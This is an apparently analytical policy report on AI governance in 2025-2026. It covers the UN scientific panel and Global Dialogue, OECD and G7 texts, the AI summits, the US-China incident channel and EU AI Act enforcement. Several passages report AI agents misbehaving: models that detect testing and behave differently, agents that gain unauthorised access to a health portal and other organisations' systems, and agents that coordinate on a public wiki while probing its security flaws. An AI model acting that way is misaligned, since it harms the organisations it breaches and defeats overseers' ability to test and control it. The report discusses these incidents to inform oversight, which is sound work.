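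Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable models, so decisions about safeguards and about when to release a model "sit inside private firms", and governments have the difficult task of aligning them with the public interest.

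The Panel has less to offer on incentives. It writes that fast international action on shared standards could reduce risk by avoiding "the race to the bottom arising from pure competition between corporations and countries". This statement is notable because experts from rival countries agreed to it, but the Panel cites no study for it and does not try to measure whether competition has reduced anyone's safety work.

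The remark about goodwill is not independent of earlier work either, since the Panel cites the International AI Safety Report for it, which Bengio also leads. Officials and researchers at a July meeting noticed that the two reports identify similar risks and gaps, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution. Some of that agreement comes from the reports having the same chair and some of the same sources.

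The Panel also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes. Few include a way to measure whether they work, and the Panel calls the evidence of their real-world effect "thin". It plans a separate brief on the question, but its report does not show which kind of rule makes developers more careful.

### Describing the danger without prescribing a remedy

At the launch, a journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it made no prescriptions, and that those would come in Geneva the following week, according to a United Nations transcript.

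Bengio's reason is a good one. The Panel needs the trust of governments that disagree about much else, and the United States had already voted against the appointment of its members. The question passed from the Panel, which may not make recommendations, to the Dialogue in Geneva, which had no power to prescribe an answer either. The General Assembly had set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share experience.

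The Panel also separates evidence from advice less clearly than the co-chairs suggested. Most readers would see mild recommendations in its statements that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems and that a platform based at the UN is "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists.

The co-chairs were blunter about commercial motives when speaking for themselves. Ressa said in a United Nations (2026) press release that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Bengio, answering a question about journalism, said that AI could be built to put honesty and facts first, though this might not be the most profitable approach. Both remarks fit the worry about crowding out, but they are personal opinions that the other 38 members did not sign.

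Critics have also questioned the Panel's independence. Its members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from a government or anyone else. That promise guards against orders from an employer, but it doesn't remove any financial interest a member has in how the industry does.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. It puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 to 4,200, but the highest is of people who registered, which may explain part of the difference.

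The co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so poorer countries need sustained investment and help.
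- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these points gives developers a duty or mentions testing frontier models. According to another United Nations transcript, a speaker on the second day recalled that Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them, but the four areas include neither. The summary is the co-chairs' own account of what they heard. Governments did not negotiate it, so no state has committed itself even to these points.

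The format made a firmer result unlikely. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against reducing the event to two days of scripted national statements. The programme for the second afternoon still set aside an hour and a half for statements by ministers and heads of delegation. The civil society coalitions complained that they had few chances to talk directly with governments. They wanted the summary to name uses of AI that states should ban or suspend, including systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

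The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. In his closing remarks, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, said that practical mechanisms were missing, not principles. He relayed a challenge to return with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". Such commitments would be an advance if they came from developers or the governments that regulate them.

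It is uncertain whether the Dialogue will continue after New York. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue beyond July 2026, and the ITU describes the Dialogue as recurrent. But Tanner and colleagues report that its mandate covers only one more meeting, whereas the Panel's members have three-year terms. The Assembly would have to agree to extend the Dialogue, probably over American objections.

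### The ITU's standards and its new commission

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, was founded in 1865. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. Its best-known rules, on who may use which radio frequencies, are binding because states accepted them by treaty. Most of its technical standards are voluntary, including those on AI.

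The ITU held its own summit, AI for Good, in Geneva directly after the Dialogue. One workshop built on the work of an ITU study group on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. At the same summit, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating models. Shared tests would address part of the Panel's complaint that companies evaluate their own models. Developers could still decline to take the tests, or release models that had failed them.

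A new AI for Good Global Commission also met for the first time that week, on 8 July. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, had launched it six days earlier with the ITU's secretary-general and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, heads of UN agencies and senior people from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's stated priority is the divide facing the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

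That is a worthy aim, and it also suits the companies. Nvidia sells the chips that a poor country would need to catch up, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, so the commission is asking its corporate members to help expand their own market. Slowing frontier development or requiring outside tests would mean asking them to give something up. The commission may do a great deal of good, but it is not a check on commercial pressure.

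### Development goals and safety goals

The Dialogue's organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In Geneva, Indonesia's minister summed up her government's position as "capacity before compliance".

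The texts show the same tension. In resolution 79/325 the Assembly listed seven topics for the Dialogue, beginning with the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. According to the United Nations page on the Dialogue, the organisers grouped the seven into four themes and put safety third, after opportunities and the divide between countries. The order of an agenda proves little by itself, but together with the submissions and the four areas of agreement, it suggests that most governments came to Geneva mainly to ask for a share of AI and only secondarily to restrain those who build it.

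They have good reasons. For a country with no data centres and few engineers, the immediate danger is being left out of AI's benefits. It gains little from a rule on frontier training, because none of its companies could afford such training anyway. A rule that slowed the spread of useful models could deprive it of better medical advice or crop forecasts.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, dispute the assumption that more access is always good. They argue that talk of closing gaps distracts from who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. They also think the Panel and the Dialogue described harms without clearly saying which companies and governments were responsible. The second criticism is stronger. Many poorer countries do want better access, and their ministers said so in Geneva, but companies are unlikely to change what they do if nobody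 names those responsible.

The two goals conflict most directly over open-weight models. A government that downloads such a model can adapt it to local needs, keep sensitive data in the country and continue using the model whatever the developer later decides. But anyone else can also download it and train away its safeguards. In a table comparing kinds of model, the Panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models, and as the highest available "but currently insufficient" for closed ones. The Assembly asked the Dialogue to discuss the development of both open models and safe AI, but none of the co-chairs' four areas of agreement covers what should happen when a powerful open model is unsafe.

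In other cases the goals coincide. The Panel describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". It also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Testing in those languages would make models safer and more useful. Capacity can also mean people who know how to test a model, and the United Nations report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier systems. UN programmes would serve both goals if they paid for testers as well as chips and connections.

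The UN's own help has so far been scattered. A UNESCO official told the Dialogue that the UN system had 623 capacity-building initiatives on AI, of which 87 (14 percent) involved more than one UN body.

### The dispute over the UN's role

Supporters of a larger UN role point out that small groups of mostly rich countries wrote many of the existing guidelines, although AI affects everyone. In Geneva the minister for the Maldives, which has about half a million people, said that his country had not come to be a footnote. Equal standing for all countries also has a practical use, because developers could avoid a safety rule that only some countries accept by moving elsewhere.

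The first criticism of the UN process is that it is slow. More than 21 months passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue. The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, those tasks would have become 8 to 38 times longer in 21 months. The Panel needed only about three months to write its report, so most of the delay came from negotiation and appointments, not from the science.

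Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN can bring people together and lend weight to their concerns, but has no legal authority to turn the discussion into duties or to hold powerful companies to account. They want the Dialogue to work towards compulsory disclosure and enforceable limits, and in the meantime to give regulators and campaigners practical tools, such as model terms for government purchases. These tools are more promising in the short run, because a ministry that refuses to buy an untested model can put pressure on its developer without waiting for a treaty.

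The United States opposes UN regulation of AI in principle, which would include regulating the American companies that lead the industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. But a day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

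The United States took part in Geneva at a low level, although Aneja and Gupta write of its "absence". A senior adviser from the White House science office gave a speech about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union used its statement to warn against a race to the bottom, according to Tanner and colleagues. Two months later Trump rejected calls for a slowdown altogether.

China supports a larger UN role in principle but is also building an alternative. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Participants in the Brookings meeting noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and some thought the organization was for show. Participants also worried that it and an American-led group on supply chains would split AI governance into two camps. Such a split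 would give each camp another reason to fear falling behind the other.

A treaty on CFCs was already in place when a scientific assessment helped persuade DuPont to give them up. The AI Panel can provide a scientific assessment, but no treaty limits frontier AI development, and the country where most of it takes place opposes giving the UN the task of limiting it.

Participants in the Brookings meeting therefore expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. One participant thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the work of other institutions instead of writing new rules.

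## Voluntary guidelines agreed outside the United Nations

Some governments wrote AI guidelines in smaller groups rather than wait for all 193 UN member states to agree. OECD members adopted the earliest of these, the AI Principles, in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. By then 47 governments had signed up, including the European Union and non-members such as Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. China had not, but in June 2019 it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing principles drawn from the OECD's.

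### The OECD's principles and a definition that became law

Under five of the ten principles, AI should be beneficial, fair and respectful of human rights, explainable, safe, and controlled by people who are accountable for it. The other five are recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and worker training. In 2024 the members added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm, but they did not specify how quickly.

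The OECD keeps a public database of national AI policies, so anyone can see what governments have announced. The database contains little about how carefully developers test their models. A government can also sign up to voluntary guidelines without any of its companies changing what they do.

The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more effect on law than its principles. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 its members changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives" and added content to the list of outputs. The new wording suits chatbots better, because they learn much of their behaviour from data and nobody writes down every objective. Under the new definition, an AI system also infers from its input how to produce an output, which EU lawmakers take to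 exclude software that only carries out rules people wrote.

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention and California's SB 53 define an AI system in nearly the same words, so a company can apply much the same test in several legal systems. But the definition covers a film recommendation service as well as a frontier model, so laws aimed at frontier developers also need a criterion such as computing power.

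### The G7 code of conduct

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began work on AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Five months later they published a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. Its 11 actions are more specific than the OECD's principles. Under the code, developers should look for dangers including models that copy themselves, offensive hacking and help with biological weapons. They should also protect model weights and publish what their systems can and cannot do.

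One of the 11 actions directly concerns crowding out. In it, the G7 leaders asked developers to prioritise safety research and investment in measures that reduce risk, but they set no amount or share. A developer could therefore claim to comply whether it spent 1 percent of its budget this way or 20 percent.

Developers do not sign the code. Since February 2025 they have been able to answer an OECD questionnaire about how they apply it. In April 2025 the OECD published the first 20 sets of answers, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies describe their research and investment in their own words, and the OECD does not audit the answers. The answers still have some value, because a company that publishes a false account of its testing risks embarrassment and possibly a case under consumer protection law.

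### What an ISO certificate establishes

In December 2023, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To meet it, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people and society, monitor the results and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. A separate certifying body inspects the company's records and interviews staff, then returns every year. A certificate normally lasts three years. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

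The certificate shows that an outsider found a working management system in the part of the business it covers, but not that any model is safe, because the certifier doesn't have to test one and the company decides how much risk to accept. Suppose a company's procedure requires a written risk assessment and a vice-president's signature before each release. The company would be following that procedure even if the vice-president signed for a model whose assessment described a serious danger, while a missing signature for a harmless model would count as a fault in the audit.

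This kind of audit can still catch steps that people skipped because commercial pressure rushed them. It also leaves a record of who knew about a danger and who accepted it. The House committee relied on such records to reconstruct Boeing's decisions about the 737 MAX.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Ten of the countries, the EU and several leading developers also agreed that governments should help test models before release. China did not join the second agreement.

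| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who held back | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul (May 2024) | 27 countries and the EU, at ministerial level | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris (February 2025) | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The US and UK | Access, sustainability and investment |
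| New Delhi (February 2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | Development and wider use |

Companies made the strongest promises at the Seoul summit. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

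That is a commitment to pause, with no exception for what rivals do, unlike the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the following year. The signatories also promised "sufficient resources" to carry out the commitments but, like Anthropic in its own policy, gave no amount.

At the Paris summit, attention shifted from safety to investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

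India's government made development its theme at the New Delhi summit, and its technology minister said pledges for AI infrastructure exceeded $250 billion. Developers also made voluntary commitments there to share anonymised statistics about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. These commitments are useful, but neither would require a company to hold back a model.

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the texts came to require less of developers. The reasons were partly political. Each host chose its own theme, many of the newer participants mainly wanted access to AI, and the American government changed in January 2025. The hosts' economic interests probably mattered too, since a government that hopes a developer will build data centres in its country has a reason not to open the meeting with restrictions.

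The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with the ITU's AI for Good, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Its two priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Safety is therefore more prominent than it was in Paris, although a summit about safe use could easily leave out how companies build the models. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the work, and that the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs organising the summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

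### Testing before release in three texts

Almost everyone who writes guidelines for AI expects developers to test a model before they release it. The wording varies a good deal:

| | OECD Principles (2024 revision) | G7 code (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Anyone with an active role in an AI system's life | Developers of the most advanced systems | The companies that signed |
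| What they should do | Manage risk in every phase; no specific test before release | Use internal and independent outside tests, especially before release | Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| What counts as safe enough | No unreasonable risk | No unreasonable risk | Risk below the company's own threshold |
| What to do about a bad result | Be able to override, repair or retire the system | Reduce the risks found | If safeguards cannot bring the risk below the threshold, do not develop or deploy |

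Suppose a developer tests a model for five days using only its own staff, finds that it gives some help with making a dangerous virus, adds a filter and releases it. Under the OECD's principles, nobody could say whether this is a breach, because that depends on what counts as an unreasonable risk. Under the G7 code, the developer falls short in one respect because it used no outside testers. Under the Seoul commitments, it had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and compliance depends mainly on whether the remaining risk exceeds the developer's own threshold.

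The Seoul text is the most precise about consequences, but each company sets its own risk threshold. If one signatory sets its threshold at 4 on some scale of danger and another sets it at 8, only the second can release a model rated 6. The less cautious company then gets to market first, though both have kept their commitments. The signatories did agree to seek views on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, which may narrow the gap between thresholds.

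None of the three texts specifies how long a test should last or how much access outside testers should have, so they provide no basis for deciding whether OpenAI's testers needed months or only days.

### The summits' shared evidence

Even a precise rule about testing would depend on tests that work and on governments agreeing about what the results mean. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report for this purpose, led by Yoshua Bengio. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the second full edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and the writers had full discretion over the content. *Time* reported that the United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

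The Australian government's summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues lists three kinds of risk: malicious use, such as cyberattacks; malfunctions, such as misleading information; and effects on society as a whole, such as lost jobs. The experts thought that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. They warned that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good test result before release may not predict how a model behaves afterwards.

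The report describes an "evidence dilemma" but makes no policy recommendations. Governments may impose measures that turn out to be useless if they act early, or act too late if they wait for firm evidence. How to resolve the dilemma depends on which mistake would be worse, which is for politicians to judge.

The drawback of the experts' independence is that no government has to accept anything in the AI report. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, which is slow but makes the conclusions harder to disown later. The UN's new panel of scientists now covers many of the same topics as the AI report for a larger membership, under a mandate from the General Assembly instead of the summits.

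### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

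The channel is meant to prevent a misunderstanding. If AI agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure without being told to, the targeted government might think the other had attacked it deliberately. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either side would convince the other that the break-in was not deliberate.

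The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or what they must tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health data portal, would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, since the direct effects were minor.

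Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. In the Australian case, OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to 央视新闻. A hotline would have been no use for most of that time, because no official knew about the intrusion.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If they did, neither government appears to have published the result. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue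 or the channel. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, VOA reported. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. In one, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" starts without a human. The second version would allow a commander to launch an attack in which drones then chose their own targets, while the first would not. Neither government has explained how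 the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

It is unclear whether the incident channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said on Chinese television in early October that he understood it was already running. In December, *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Hà Nội Mới, noted that the two governments had not announced whether the channel was running. Rudd may still be right, since governments can use a channel without publicising it.

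A working channel could make a crisis less likely, but it would do little to slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals hold back only if each can see the other's progress, which a hotline for accidents would not show them. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up to its rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

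Other countries are working with both the United States and China, and the split into two camps that some participants in the Brookings meeting feared is so far incomplete. China's World AI Cooperation Organization had grown from 29 members to 37 by late November, and Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, had 26 signatories, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia signed a Pax Silica declaration in November and within days agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety.

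### The case for voluntary texts, and against

Governments can write voluntary texts quickly. The G7 needed five months for its code, while the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act after proposing it and has since postponed some of the duties. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, said on 5 December 2026 that regulation will lag behind the technology, so people should not "wait to be compelled" (Pylas, 2026, *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead*). She spoke a day after King Charles gathered industry executives to present a set of principles for responsible AI. She added that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement.

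Voluntary guidelines can also attract signatories that would refuse a treaty. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit. Such guidelines also give lawmakers a draft to work from, such as the OECD's definition or the safety framework. Sixteen months after the companies in Seoul promised to publish frameworks, California made them compulsory for large frontier developers. By then legislators had real examples, which made it harder for the industry to call the idea impractical.

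One objection to these guidelines is that their wording is vague. A company that takes "as appropriate" to mean "always" pays for more tests and releases its models later than a rival that takes it to mean "rarely". A vague text may therefore put the most conscientious signatory at a disadvantage, which is the problem it was supposed to solve. Better drafting could fix much of this, for instance by specifying a minimum testing period or the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

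More precise wording would not create a penalty, however. In Gan's model a voluntary pledge by all the laboratories fails because each gains by breaking it, and that would be true however clear the pledge was. Breaking a pledge can do some harm to a laboratory's reputation, and customers or insurers can add a further penalty by refusing to do business without an ISO certificate. Metreweli wanted developers to let others test their products before release, as happens in aviation and medicine, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). In those industries a regulator can keep a product that fails off the market, whereas an AI developer can still release a model that fails a voluntary test.

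## Binding rules and how economic aims have shaped them

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose AI models and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. Nobody has that power under a voluntary guideline. The Act is the most demanding of the binding rules covered here, which also include laws in California and New York and a treaty that is not yet in force. Negotiators and legislators weakened or delayed parts of each, often for economic reasons.

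### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024). States that join must keep AI consistent with human rights and give people a way to complain when AI violates theirs. They must also adopt measures to find and reduce risks, including tests before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses. They report to a conference of members within two years. They settle disputes with each other by negotiation rather than in court.

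These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies directly. Ukraine will take unspecified "other appropriate measures". Euractiv reported in January 2024 that American negotiators wanted to leave companies out unless a state opted to include them, while the Commission wanted to cover them by default. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that the resulting lack of clarity could jeopardise the treaty's aim, because private companies develop and deploy so much AI.

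The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The research exemption matters most to frontier developers, since much of the danger now comes from models they have not released.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty record, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. Even if four more signatories ratified on 10 January 2027, the treaty would not apply until 1 May. It could take effect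 without any large state ratifying, because ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay would be enough.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises an explanation by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the treaty "expressive hard law". A government that signs can say it supports human rights in AI without having to change its laws yet, though it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification often needs a vote in parliament, and governments may hesitate to limit their freedom to regulate while competitors accept no similar limits.

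Ratification by the EU changes little for developers either, because the EU will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which already binds them. In November 2026 the European Parliament called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. In the same resolution, members asked the EU to "scale up European technology".

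### One developer's duties under the AI Act

The AI Act nearly left out general-purpose models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Under the compromise, all developers of general-purpose models have some duties, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" have more. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

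Alder, a hypothetical American developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, is training a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell it in Europe. The Act applies to Alder even if it has no European office, and Alder must appoint a representative in Europe. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold.

Like every developer of general-purpose models, Alder must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because of the systemic risk, Alder must also protect the model against theft, test it (including by trying to make it misbehave) and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the dangers.

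The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. If Alder signs, it must write a safety framework and, by the time the model goes on sale, send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code suggests that at least 20 working days is enough time to evaluate most systemic risks. The testers who complained of having only days could cite that figure, although it is an example and not a strict minimum.

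Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which weakened the pause commitments in their own policies, have therefore accepted a similar commitment in Europe. As under the Seoul commitments, each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, but a regulator can now question them.

After release, a customer's agent running on Alder's model breaks into a hospital's computers. The Act requires Alder to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, its first report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, or two if the attack seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reduce the temptation to hide incidents.

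A breach of the Act could cost Alder up to €600 million, which is 3 percent of its turnover. That may not deter it. If skipping some tests brought in an extra €200 million and Alder expected a 20 percent chance of paying the full fine, the expected penalty would be only €120 million. An order restricting the model's sale could cost far more, so the power to issue one probably matters more to a large developer than the fine.

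*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

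### Four months of European enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer.

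The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit the site's security flaws, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly.

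In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the attacks their models had carried out during tests, including the one on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model had broken into three organisations after an outside testing company mistakenly gave it real internet access. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it has not fined either company.

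Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. EU legislators exempted research and testing before a model goes on the market, partly to protect innovation. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. A court could reject this broad reading. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from development, and this requirement would have little effect if everything before release were exempt.

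Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future ones. The attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and an attack by an unreleased model alone would probably be harder to bring under the Act. If courts read the exemption for unreleased models broadly, a developer could use its most capable model internally for months with few duties under European law, even though an escape during that time might do great damage.

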